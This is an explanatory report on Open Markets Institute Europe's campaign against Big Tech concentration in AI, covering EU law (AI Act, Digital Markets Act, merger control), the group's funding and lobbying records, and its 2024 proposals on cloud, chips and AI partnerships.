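# Open Markets Institute's European lobbying against Big Tech concentration in AI

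## Open Markets Institute Europe and the EU laws it works on

Open Markets Institute Europe (OMI Europe) is the Brussels arm of the Open Markets Institute (OMI), an anti-monopoly think tank in Washington. On AI, it wants the European Union to stop a few companies, above all Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from controlling what everyone else needs to build and sell the technology. This "AI stack" includes chips, cloud computing, data, models, and the products through which people access them. The group asks the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to open up dominant cloud services, be stricter about acquisitions and help European alternatives grow, but it does not want European giants to replace American ones. *Exit Strategy*, a September 2026 OMI Europe position paper by Verdi, Colville and Wierzbicka, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had captured 70% of Europe's cloud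 market, and argued that Europe should not depend on any single large provider, wherever it is based.

### Origins and outlook

OMI began in 2009 as a programme at New America, another Washington think tank. Barry Lynn, a former business journalist, ran the programme and is now OMI's executive director. The programme split from New America over a European case. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google, a major funder of New America, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and Lynn posted a statement on New America's website praising the decision. According to InfluenceWatch's *Open Markets Institute*, the statement disappeared from the site and then reappeared without explanation, after which New America's leadership cut all ties with the programme. Lynn's team became an independent organisation that September.

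The two sides disagree about why New America dismissed the team. In *The Open Markets Team Begins New Chapter Stronger Than Ever* (2017), on Common Dreams, the team cited a New York Times report that New America dismissed them after they commended the EU. Morris reported in *‘Censored’ by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade* (2017) that Anne-Marie Slaughter, then head of New America, said Lynn had behaved dishonestly as a colleague and had planned a campaign to damage the think tank's reputation. She conceded that relying on private donors is in tension with intellectual independence. OMI also has private donors, including the Omidyar Network and the Hewlett Foundation.

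Lynn's quarrel with Google follows from his view of what competition policy is for. Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly asked whether a merger or business practice harms consumers, usually through higher prices. OMI cares about prices too, but it also asks who gains power over whom. On its old page at New America, the programme accused large corporations of making people "pay more for less", endangering national security and threatening the liberties of entrepreneurs and workers. OMI now lists stronger democracies first among the things competition policy should help to build. Lina Khan, its former legal director, took similar ideas into government in 2021 as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American competition authorities.

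Max von Thun, who directs OMI Europe, applies this to Europe, which buys much of its technology abroad. In *Welcome to the Nexus* (2026), the first post of the group's newsletter, he argues that European leaders accepted concentration for decades because it promised economies of scale and low prices. He says Europe became dependent as a result, and that companies and states now use that dependence for political ends. He cites Elon Musk's use of the social network X to influence politics in Germany, Spain and the UK, China's export controls on rare earths, and, inside Europe, the media empire of the French billionaire Vincent Bolloré. On this view, a supplier with low prices can still do harm by cutting off its customers or influencing public debate.

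These examples support the claim that private economic power can become political power. They give less support to von Thun's larger claim that concentration is the root cause of Europe's weak growth. In the same post, he also blames barriers between national markets, citing an International Monetary Fund estimate that they work like a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. Monopoly does not obviously explain those barriers. Critics also fault OMI's combative style and its grasp of economics, and InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, repeats these criticisms. Part of the disagreement is about scale. Training a leading AI model costs a lot, and someone who judges markets by price and quality might accept three or four very large suppliers if they kept competing, but OMI would still object to their power.

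### The European arm

OMI worked on European questions long before it had much of a European staff. Von Thun writes that it has been involved in Europe for more than a decade. By February 2024, when he commented on Microsoft's partnership with the French AI company Mistral, OMI was already calling him "OMI Europe director", but he writes that OMI Europe launched in 2026. The launch probably added staff and a more formal structure to work already under way.

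The Open Markets Institute announced that expansion in April 2026. Von Thun, who oversees it, had previously advised British parliamentarians on economic policy and businesses on EU and UK technology and competition policy. Giorgos Verdi joined as policy and advocacy lead to inform policy debates and build coalitions. He had led research on technology and geopolitics at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. According to the institute's *Giorgos Verdi* profile, he had also advised start-ups on EU digital policy and run a campaign for a Member of the European Parliament. George Colville, who had come to the institute on a Talos Fellowship placement, became policy analyst. The institute's staff list also includes Claire Lavin, a research fellow who works on EU competition policy.

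The group announced a ten-member advisory council along with the new hires. Its best-known members are Marietje Schaake, a former Member of the European Parliament who wrote *The Tech Coup*, and Tommaso Valletti, a professor at Imperial College London who was once the Commission's chief competition economist. In the announcement, Schaake said AI is "accelerating the concentration of power" in companies that already dominate markets and politics. Most of the other members are academics or think-tank researchers in law, economics and European policy. The council gives the group expertise and contacts but only a partly outside view, because three of its members hold other positions at OMI: Valletti and the competition lawyer Liza Lovdahl Gormsen sit on its academic advisory board, and Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, is a senior fellow.

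### The AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, as *The AI Act and IP rights*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts demanding requirements on others, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. OMI usually calls these foundation models.

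Since 2 August 2025 every provider of such a model has had to do the following:

- Draw up technical documentation, and make it available to the authorities and to companies that want to build on the model.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the Act treats them as posing systemic risk. Providers of models in that class must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

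A model falls into the higher class mainly because of its capability. The Act presumes systemic risk when the total computation used in training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also consider a model's reach, including how many business users it has in the EU. This is the closest the Act comes to considering market size. A wide reach leads to more safety work, but the Act does not require providers to license their models to rivals, charge them a fair price or sell part of their business.

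### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) deals with market power. Its stated purpose is "contestable and fair markets" in the digital sector, which roughly means markets that newcomers can enter and in which business customers get decent terms. The DMA has applied since May 2023. It covers only companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only for particular core platform services.

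The law lists ten types of core platform service: intermediation services (online marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Cloud computing and virtual assistants matter most for AI. AI models are not listed as a separate type, and adding a type requires new legislation.

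The quicker route to designation runs through numbers. A company must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold an entrenched position, or be likely to hold one soon. The Commission presumes all three when the company passes these thresholds, most of which Linklaters' *Are you a CPS provider?* sets out:

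- For impact, at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
- For the gateway test, at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- For the entrenched position, the same user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

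A company that passes the size thresholds has to notify the Commission, but can argue that it is not a gateway despite its size. In February 2024 the Commission accepted such arguments for Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's search engine Bing.

The second route is for companies that miss the thresholds. For example, a cloud provider worth €1 trillion might serve 200,000 European businesses and have four million people logging in each month. It would be far above the thresholds for financial size and business users but far below the one for end users, which lawmakers set with consumer services in mind. The Commission can then open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within about twelve months, and judge the three criteria directly, using factors such as the company's size, its advantages from data and scale, and how hard it is for customers to leave. The Commission took this route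 with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which missed the thresholds but were, it found, the two largest cloud providers in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

A designated gatekeeper has a fixed list of duties. For example, it must let app developers use other payment systems, make its messaging service work with smaller ones on request, and let users take their data elsewhere. It may not rank its own products above rivals' products, or combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. The Commission does not have to show that a practice has hurt anyone before a duty applies, and it can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. The weakness is that lawmakers wrote the list in advance, largely from experience with search engines, app stores and social networks.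 A duty that makes sense for an app store may do little for a company trying to move its data from one cloud to another.

### Merger control and abuse of dominance

Competition law is older and covers every industry, so regulators can apply it to an AI model without first deciding whether the model counts as a platform.

Under EU merger control, companies whose sales exceed certain thresholds must notify the Commission of a planned merger or takeover and wait for its approval. The Commission can clear the deal, attach conditions, or prohibit it if it would significantly impede effective competition. OMI joined three other organisations in asking for an in-depth investigation of Google's purchase of the cloud security company Wiz. Two gaps matter for AI. The rules cover deals in which one company gains control of another, so a large investment that does not give control can fall outside them.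 And because the thresholds are based on sales, a start-up with valuable researchers and hardly any revenue may fall below them, although national authorities can refer some smaller deals to the Commission.

The strictness of merger control also depends on what the Commission counts as harm. In its *European Merger Guidelines* submission, OMI Europe asked the Commission to weigh a merger's effects on privacy, workers, media diversity and democratic debate. The group welcomed the Commission's draft guidelines as overdue, but von Thun and Lavin complained that the text favoured scale and gave large companies new efficiency arguments for getting deals through, according to the Open Markets Institute's summary of their article.

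EU law allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to abuse that position, for instance by shutting out rivals or imposing unfair terms. The Commission mostly enforces this rule after the abuse has happened. It must define the market, show that the company dominates it, and show that the conduct was abusive. It can then impose fines and order changes, in some cases including the sale of part of the business. Open Markets Institute Europe applauded when the Commission announced that it might require Google to sell part of its online advertising business.

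Proving a competition case can take years. The Google case that Lynn praised in 2017 formally opened in 2010, and the EU's highest court did not dismiss Google's final appeal until 2024. The Commission can order interim measures during a case, and it said it intended to do so against Meta after preliminarily finding that the company may have abused its position by keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. But such orders are rare, and the Commission has to show a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition.

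### Why the AI Act suits the group least

If three companies came to own every leading AI model and the data centres that run them, all three could still comply fully with the AI Act. They would document their models, respect copyright, assess risks and report incidents, as the Act's drafters intended, but the concentration of ownership, which is the main problem for OMI, would remain. Under the DMA, the Commission could at least examine whether the companies' cloud services were gateways. Under competition law, it could have reviewed the takeovers that led to this concentration, or could still pursue the companies for shutting out rivals.

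The Act might even help the largest companies a little, since a legal and safety department costs a small developer proportionally more than it costs Google. The exemption for open-source models and the higher bar for systemic risk soften that effect. The documentation duty also helps a start-up that builds on someone else's model, by giving it a right to know what the model can and cannot do. But the duty gives the start-up no say over the price and no protection if the model's owner launches a competing product.

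## Funding, the lobby register and meetings with the Commission

Much of what OMI Europe wants depends on decisions by Commission officials, such as whether to open a market investigation into a cloud provider or how closely to examine a merger. The Transparency Register, the EU's public database of organisations that try to influence its laws and policies, is the obvious place to look for the group's contacts with those officials. Its entry was not available under either "Open Markets Institute" or "Open Markets Institute Europe", so it is unclear whether the group is registered or how often it has met Commission officials. Other records show a few of its contacts and a good deal about its finances, but almost nothing about how much of its money goes to Europe.

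### What a register entry contains

According to the European Commission's *Transparency register* page, the register shows who lobbyists are, which interests they pursue and what budgets they have. Organisations supply this information themselves. LobbyFacts, a website run by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, republishes the official data and keeps older versions, but it also reproduces any mistakes in the entries.

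An entry for OMI Europe might look like that of Open Future, a small think tank that works on digital policy. Open Future first registered in March 2021. For 2022 it declared no lobbying costs and five people whose lobbying added up to 1.6 full-time jobs. One of them had a pass to the European Parliament. LobbyFacts' *Stichting Open Future* page also lists no high-level meetings with the Commission.

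Since September 2021, organisations that do not represent commercial interests have not had to state a lobbying budget, so the blank under Open Future's lobbying costs does not mean it spent nothing on lobbying. These organisations instead report their total budget for all their work worldwide. An entry for OMI would therefore probably not give a separate figure for its lobbying in Brussels.

Commissioners and senior officials are supposed to meet only registered lobbyists. The EU Transparency Register guidelines also require registration for a long-term pass to Parliament or a speaking slot at a committee's public hearing, but they only recommend that participants in the Commission's public consultations give a register number. OMI Europe could therefore have submitted its written comments on the DMA, which Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act*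 describes, whether or not it was registered.

### Meetings with the Commission

Until the end of 2024, only the commissioners, their personal staff and the directors-general who run the Commission's departments, about 400 people in all, had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. In December 2024 the Commission extended the duty to all its managers (Kergueno, 2025, *New data, more corporate access*). That raised the number to about 1,500 from early 2025.

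OMI has worked on AI since 2023. If von Thun had met a head of unit that autumn to discuss the AI Act, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the text, the Commission would not have had to publish any record of the meeting. Even a complete list of OMI's published meetings would therefore show little about the first two years of its AI work. The list would be more useful from 2025 on, but it would still leave out conversations with the more junior officials who handle cases and write first drafts.

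Many organisations compete for officials' time. Lobbyists held 5,813 meetings with the Commission between December 2024 and 7 April 2025, and non-governmental organisations accounted for 16% of them, or roughly 930, according to Transparency International EU data reported by Euronews (Trindade Pereira, 2025). Think tanks have their own category in the register, so that share may leave out groups like OMI. By late April 2026 the total had reached 27,523 meetings and the register listed more than 17,000 organisations, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026). The register had listed nearly 13,000 a year earlier. Part of that growth may come from the new rules, which give more officials a reason to ask visitors whether they have registered.

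Some contact with the Commission takes place at public events rather than in lobby meetings. CERRE's *Digital Platforms Summit 2026* (2026), the programme for a conference held by a Brussels think tank on regulation, listed von Thun on a panel about enforcing the DMA. The other speakers included Denis Sparas, a deputy head of unit in the Commission department that shares responsibility for the law, and people from Apple, Mozilla and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies. Panels like this let a small group put its case directly to an official, but with its opponents on the same stage. The programme also called von Thun's employer the "Open Market Institute", so a search for the correct name could miss it.

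### Meetings with members of Parliament

Names are a much bigger problem in the Parliament's records. Members who steer a law through Parliament have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists since 2019, and all other members since November 2023. MP of the Week's *Methodology & caveats* explains that nobody polices the declarations. The site reuses the Parliament's official data and had collected records of 65,238 meetings by June 2026.

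OMI does not appear by name in the site's meeting lists for two members of the European Parliament whose work overlaps with OMI Europe's. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal with 187 listed meetings, led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act. Laura Ballarín Cereza, a Spanish social democrat with 196, sits on the internal market committee. But these are only two of 718 members, and their meetings make up about 0.6% of those on the site.

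The lists also show why a missing name proves little. MP of the Week's *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026) lists OpenAI three times: once as a registered company, once under the same legal name but "not in register", and once as "Open ai", also "not in register". MP of the Week's *Laura BALLARÍN CEREZA* (2026) lists five meetings with the European consumer organisation BEUC under four descriptions, and only one of them links to the register, even though BEUC prints its register number on its letters. A search for "BEUC" in the registered entries alone would find none of the five.

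Coalitions make OMI's contacts even harder to trace. In October 2024 Ballarín Cereza met People vs Big Tech, a network of campaign groups, but the record does not list the groups that took part. OMI often works through joint letters and alliances, so some of its contacts could easily be recorded under another organisation's name.

Members also publish their meetings at different rates. Every member of the Green group had published meetings, but nearly 40% of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group and the members without a group had published none, according to Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*. The records are therefore more likely to show an organisation's contacts with the Greens than its contacts with the far right.

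### Income and spending

OMI's finances are easier to follow because American charities must file yearly tax returns, which the news outlet ProPublica summarises. The figures cover the whole organisation.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $5.04 million | $2.72 million | +$2.32 million |
| 2020 | $2.59 million | $4.02 million | −$1.43 million |
| 2021 | $2.75 million | $2.91 million | −$0.16 million |
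| 2022 | $3.95 million | $2.94 million | +$1.01 million |
| 2023 | $3.77 million | $3.78 million | −$0.01 million |
| 2024 | $2.87 million | $3.92 million | −$1.05 million |

In 2024 OMI took in $2,871,589, all from contributions, and spent $3,918,043. Revenue fell by about a quarter from the year before. Charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year it is promised and spend it over several years, so one bad year is not necessarily a sign of financial trouble. This may explain why OMI had a large surplus in 2019 and a large deficit in 2020. Still, OMI ended 2024 with net assets of $1.85 million, less than six months of spending at that year's rate.

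About 65% of the 2024 spending went on salaries and executive pay. The summary does not show how much went to Europe. It names seven well-paid employees, including Lynn, who earned $184,842. Von Thun is not among them, but such lists cover only the highest-paid staff. The filings stop more than a year before the European expansion of April 2026, so they cannot show who paid for it.

The Ford Foundation may have paid for some of OMI's European work. It approved $500,000 for OMI in October 2024 and added $215,000 in May 2025, for a period ending in September 2026, according to the foundation's *General Support* page. Spread evenly over the two years, the total is $357,500 a year, or about 9% of what OMI spent in 2024. The money was for general support rather than a specific project, so OMI could use it in Brussels, Washington or anywhere else.

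### Donors and the promise to take no corporate money

Open Markets Institute (OMI) says on its donation page, *Fighting Monopolies*, that it takes no corporate money, to avoid conflicts of interest, and relies instead on foundations and individuals.

The most recent donor list from the Open Markets Institute (OMI), dated August 2021, covers gifts above $10,000 (Open Markets Institute, 2021). The largest named donor is the Knight Foundation, which gave at least $1 million over several years. The others range from the Open Society Foundations, founded by the financier George Soros, to the conservative Smith Richardson Foundation, so OMI did not depend on one political camp. None of the named donors is an operating company.

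Four of the thirteen entries are anonymous, however, including one of more than $1 million and another of at least $500,000. The anonymous gifts total at least $1.61 million and the named ones at least $2.07 million, based on the lowest figure in each band. OMI presumably knows who these donors are, and it may have turned companies away as promised, but outsiders cannot verify this. The tax summaries do not help, because they report all contributions on one line and do not name donors. The list is also more than five years old.

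Foundations have their own aims. In 2019 the Hewlett Foundation gave OMI $250,000 over two years to help "establish a new anti-monopoly consensus", according to Hewlett's *Open Markets* page. That is a political goal, and Hewlett would presumably not have kept funding a group that changed its mind about monopoly. But a foundation like Hewlett does not sell a browser or a cloud service, so it would not earn anything from a decision against Google.

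### Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation supported OMI's 2024 report on AI and competition policy. The foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, the technology company that makes the Firefox browser.

Mozilla's business gives good reason to see a conflict of interest. Firefox competes with browsers from Google, Apple and Microsoft, and the DMA makes gatekeepers offer their users a choice of browser. Mozilla can therefore gain customers when the Commission enforces the law strictly, as OMI asks it to. In 2023 Mozilla started a small AI company, Mozilla.ai, which would benefit if the Commission weakened the hold of the largest companies. The Mozilla Corporation also lobbies on its own account. It is in the Transparency Register, and in spring 2026 it met McNamara about a package of changes to EU digital laws and Ballarín Cereza about a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act.

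However, the foundation is a non-profit with no shareholders. OMI's views also long predate the grant. Lynn praised the Commission's fine on Google seven years before the report came out. Mozilla's interests are also not fully aligned with OMI's. Firefox has long earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be its default search engine, and Mozilla argued against a ban on such payments in the US government's case against Google. If Mozilla had wanted to protect that revenue, it would have had some reason to ask for a milder report.

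OMI would very likely have reached similar conclusions without Mozilla's help, so the grant is weak evidence that the money changed its opinion. It is better evidence that the promise of "no corporate money" is too simple. OMI takes no cheques from companies, but at least one of its funders has a business interest in what it recommends.

Disclosure would address most of these concerns, and people in Brussels have been asking for more of it. In June 2025, BEUC complained to Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's most senior competition official, about "the opaque nature of lobbying on competition issues", and put some of the blame on authors and speakers in the field (BEUC, 2025). Much of the concern was about industry money, but a think tank that criticises industry should meet the same standard. For OMI, that would mean keeping an up-to-date donor list and noting Mozilla's business interests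 wherever it uses the 2024 report to support a request to the Commission.

### The budgets of large technology companies

Five large technology companies spent more than €35 million on lobbying the EU in 2025. OMI spent $3.9 million in 2024 on all its work in the United States and Europe. The two figures are not directly comparable because OMI's covers all its activities, not just EU lobbying.

A think tank with a worldwide budget of €3 million and two people in Brussels would have the same figure in the lobby register as a company worth €1 trillion that spends €3 million on lobbying the EU, even though most of the think tank's money would pay for research, rent and staff elsewhere. Transparency International EU warns in its *Lobbyists* database that such side-by-side comparisons are "factually misleading", and it wants the same reporting rules for everyone.

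The direct comparison understates the gap for OMI. If, purely for illustration, a quarter of its 2024 spending had gone to Europe, the European arm would have cost just under $1 million. That is less than 3% of what the five companies spent, and some of it would have paid for research.

Budgets are a poor measure of influence, since a well-timed paper can matter more than a dozen meetings, but they pay for staff who can meet officials repeatedly. McNamara's list has three meetings each with Meta and OpenAI, two each with Amazon and Anthropic, and one with Microsoft. It also includes civil society groups, among them European Digital Rights and the Future of Life Institute, but only once each.

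## 2023 to 2024: the AI Act, competition law and AI partnerships

OMI played a small part in the 2023 debate over the AI Act. The public record of its work on the law consists of one joint letter about general-purpose models, plus a report and a newspaper article about AI more broadly, and includes no amendments from OMI. The group put much more effort into competition policy, mainly through a joint submission to the Commission in March 2024 and a long report later that year.

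### The AI Act negotiations

One of the last disputes over the Act was about what to require of companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Spain, negotiating for the member states, wanted binding rules. Under its proposal of 7 November 2023, the Commission alone would enforce some of these rules and could demand access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). "High-impact" models would also have to undergo adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. France, backed by Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules, and the talks paused that month, as Davies reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (2023).

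OMI signed a letter supporting the Spanish proposal, along with researchers, think tanks and other civil society groups. The signatories called it "a balanced approach to regulating foundation models", according to Euractiv's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023). They wanted developers to take responsibility for their models and governments to resist lobbying by large technology companies, according to a summary titled *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks*.

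This argument was mainly about safety, but it also concerned competition. If developers have no legal duties, the smaller companies that build products on their models have to deal with any faults, usually without being able to inspect the models.

The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, so OMI's side largely won. The result is weak evidence of OMI's own influence, because OMI was one of many signatories and the European Parliament already had a cross-party position in favour of such duties.

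OMI's report *AI in the Public Interest*, published on 15 November 2023, argued that a handful of companies were using their existing monopoly power to take control of AI's future. *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, a Guardian article von Thun co-wrote that month, criticised the British government's AI summit for listening to large technology companies more than to civil society and for dwelling too much on "far-fetched existential risks".

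### Von Thun's case for acting at once

Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. In early 2024, von Thun wrote an article for the news site Euractiv, *EU does not need to wait for the AI Act to act*. He praised the EU for the world's first serious attempt at binding rules on AI, but objected that they would come too late. The duties on general-purpose models would not apply until mid-2025 at the earliest, and most of the others would start in mid-2026. He argued that a few companies were already using their hold on computing, data and talent to take over the market, and were tying potential rivals to themselves through exclusive deals. He urged the Commission to use competition law and the DMA, which were already in force.

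Von Thun was right about the timing, but the Act would have done little about concentration even if it had applied immediately. The think tank cep noted in *EU AI Act a milestone met but key challenges remain* that the Act does not directly address the "emerging monopoly-like structure of the AI market" and recommended using competition law instead.

In January 2024 the European Commission asked for views on competition in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. OMI replied in March in a joint submission with Foxglove, ARTICLE 19, the Mozilla Foundation, SOMO, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' Enforce unit, Rebalance Now and the AI Now Institute, an American research group that also published the submission.

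### The argument about the AI stack

The eight groups argued that looking only at AI models would miss the problem, because every developer depends on other layers of the AI stack that a few companies control. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (Von Thun and Hanley, 2024) made the same argument at greater length and with more figures. Hanley was a legal analyst at OMI.

Chips were the most concentrated layer. Von Thun and Hanley wrote that Nvidia and the Taiwanese company TSMC each had a share of roughly 80% to 95%, Nvidia in designing the most advanced chips and TSMC in making them. Many developers also rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, which makes it harder to switch to another company's chips. When chips are scarce, the largest companies can outbid everyone else.

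Most start-ups rent computing power instead of buying chips. In early 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the cloud market. The eight groups pointed out that developers need computing power to run a model for customers as well as to train it. They therefore doubted that the public supercomputers the EU planned to offer for training would do much for competition. A start-up could train its model on a public machine and still need a large cloud company to run it for customers.

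Large companies also had advantages in data, staff and money. Much of the text used for training is public, but cleaning and labelling it, licensing more and fighting copyright claims all take money. A popular product also generates data about its users, which the company can use to improve the product. Skilled staff were scarce, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the employees of the start-up Inflection AI. Von Thun and Hanley's cash figures for Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple add up to about $414 billion.

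The last obstacle was reaching customers. Google was adding its Gemini chatbot to its search engine, and Microsoft was building its Copilot assistant into its office software. Amazon's Bedrock service sold access to other companies' models alongside its own. A newcomer with a better model might therefore have to sell it through a competitor. Open models, which developers can download and adapt, were only a partial solution. Meta's licence, for example, barred companies from using its model to train rival language models.

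The figures show that chips and cloud computing were concentrated, but they don't measure the harm this was doing. The eight groups conceded that some of the harms they described were still hypothetical. Many of their examples came from older markets such as online shopping and app stores. One of the few from AI was a report that Microsoft had threatened to cut off rival search engines' access to its search data if they used the data to build their own AI tools.

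### How a partnership works: Microsoft and OpenAI

Much of OMI's argument was about deals in which a cloud company invests in a model developer, which then buys computing power from its investor. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the investor's cloud. The investor keeps its stake and gets $8 billion back as revenue, from which it has to pay for chips and electricity. A pension fund that invested $10 billion would get only the stake. The cloud company can therefore afford to offer more, and it also wins a large customer that its rivals would have wanted.

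Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. According to von Thun and Hanley, OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, exclusively, and Microsoft reportedly had a stake of close to 50% and a right to 75% of OpenAI's profits. Microsoft also used OpenAI's models in Copilot and sold access to them through Azure, so it could earn money from both OpenAI's computing bills and the customers who used OpenAI's models.

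Von Thun and Hanley expected such deals to weaken competition between the partners, because OpenAI would not want to upset the company that supplied its money and computing power, and Microsoft would not want to undermine its own investment. They cited Microsoft's decision to drop its Cortana voice assistant after launching Copilot, but this is weak evidence, since a company might replace an ageing product with a better one anyway. The exclusivity clause is a stronger point, because it kept other cloud companies from competing for OpenAI's business.

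In January 2024 the Commission said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. This depended on whether Microsoft had gained "decisive influence" over OpenAI, which usually means a majority of the votes or the power to block major decisions. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not gained lasting control. The Commission closed its merger review but kept examining the partnership under other competition rules.

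Von Thun and Hanley described three other cases in which authorities could not review a deal:

- Germany's competition authority believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI as early as 2019. It could not act because OpenAI had not had substantial business in Germany until 2023.
- The Commission decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff did amount to a merger, but the deal fell below the EU's thresholds. A recent court ruling had also limited national authorities' power to refer smaller deals to Brussels.
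- The British authority ended its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, another model developer, because Anthropic's turnover in the UK was too low.

These authorities found that they had no power to review the deal, not that it was harmless. Their findings are good evidence for OMI's claim that merger law had a gap.

### What OMI asked for

The submission and the 2024 report overlap, but von Thun and Hanley went further, particularly on breaking up companies. Some of the proposals needed new laws, while others only required the Commission to use its existing powers.

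| Area | Proposal | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships | Investigate them as agreements that restrict competition, and undo them if necessary | No |
| Abuse of dominance | Stop cloud companies from favouring their own AI, if necessary by making them sell their cloud business | Perhaps, for break-ups |
| Cloud services under the DMA | Designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure | No |
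| AI models under the DMA | Add foundation models to the list of core platform services | Yes |
| Merger control | Cover minority stakes, large transfers of data and mass hiring of staff | Probably |
| Takeovers by dominant companies | Presume them illegal unless the buyer can show they would not harm competition | Probably |
| Market investigations | Let the Commission impose remedies on a whole market without proving that any company broke the law | Yes |
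| Access and switching | Give cloud customers equal terms, and make it easier to move data and models between providers | Largely |

*Open Markets & Partner Civil Society Organisations Urge EU Regulators to Address Concentration in AI*, the Open Markets Institute's announcement of the submission, highlighted merger reform and the presumption against takeovers. The case for the presumption is that regulators find it hard to predict the effects of a takeover, while the companies involved have more information and more money for lawyers. Von Thun and Hanley noted that authorities had reviewed only a few AI acquisitions by dominant technology companies and had blocked none. Google, for example, bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for $400 million.

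The groups did not discuss the main drawback, which is that some start-ups might never get funding if the richest buyers could rarely complete a purchase. Many investors back start-ups in the hope of selling them to a large company.

Von Thun and Hanley suggested separate ownership of cloud computing and AI services, of AI models and operating systems, and of chips and cloud computing. They argued that rules on conduct are easy to evade, citing the €561 million fine that Microsoft received in 2013 for breaking a promise to offer users a choice of browsers. However, EU law allows a break-up only if no change in conduct would be equally effective and less burdensome.

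Banning companies from owning both chip and cloud businesses could also strengthen Nvidia, because the large cloud companies are among the few that can afford to develop alternatives to its chips. Von Thun and Hanley objected that the cloud companies' chips do little for other companies, but a ban might remove even those alternatives.

They saw the AI Act as a supplement to competition rules. Its transparency duties could help outsiders understand a model, they argued, but competition rules would have to give other businesses fair access to it. They also suggested EU rules requiring cloud companies to treat customers equally, as telecoms and energy networks must. OMI returned to this idea in *AI and Market Concentration*, which calls for regulating cloud computing as a public utility.

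### Nvidia and Run:ai

OMI also asked the Commission for a full investigation of Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up. Run:ai's software divides AI work among many chips so that fewer sit idle. One risk was that Nvidia would make its chips work less well with competing software.

The deal was too small for automatic EU review, but Italy's competition authority had the power to examine it and referred it to Brussels. In December 2024 the Commission approved it without conditions after a preliminary review. The Commission thought Nvidia probably dominated the market for graphics chips in data centres, but found that customers would still have other software that worked with those chips. OMI did not get the full investigation it wanted, but this deal, unlike the Microsoft deals, was reviewed for its likely effects on competition.

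### The software industry's reply

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with more than 400 members, including cloud providers, answered the same call for views. Its *Software & Information Industry Association Submission to the European Commission* (2024) accepted part of OMI's description, agreeing that a handful of companies dominated the chip layer, that a new chip factory would cost tens of billions of euros, and that data and skilled staff were hard to get.

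SIIA disagreed about cloud computing, which it called "thriving, dynamic, and highly competitive". It argued that cloud companies make it easier to enter the AI market because start-ups can rent computing power as they need it instead of building data centres. It counted more than 1,600 cloud infrastructure start-ups and cited a survey in which 81% of public cloud users had at least two providers. Amazon's share of spending on cloud infrastructure had fallen from 45% in 2019 to 39% in 2021. SIIA also noted that cloud services made up no more than 15% of global IT spending in 2021.

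The point about renting is good, and OMI's account gives it too little weight. The figures are less persuasive. Most of them predate ChatGPT, and a company's ordinary office servers are no substitute for the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a large model. A company with two providers may still find it hard to switch between them. Amazon lost share, but SIIA's own figures show Microsoft and Google among the companies growing faster, so the three largest providers may not have become any less dominant as a group.

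SIIA also argued that existing EU law "should more than suffice" for the short to medium term, citing the Commission's preliminary look under merger rules at Microsoft's investments in OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Three months later, the Commission closed the OpenAI review because it had found that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of the company. SIIA and OMI both recognised that the rules against restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance still applied, but those rules are slower to use.

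Probably the best defence of partnerships, which SIIA did not offer, is that they fund new competitors. Few other investors could have given OpenAI or Anthropic as much money and computing power. The success of both companies since 2024 supports this view. They now compete directly with Google, one of Anthropic's investors. Customers can choose among several leading developers, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply, whereas OMI had warned of fewer choices and higher prices.

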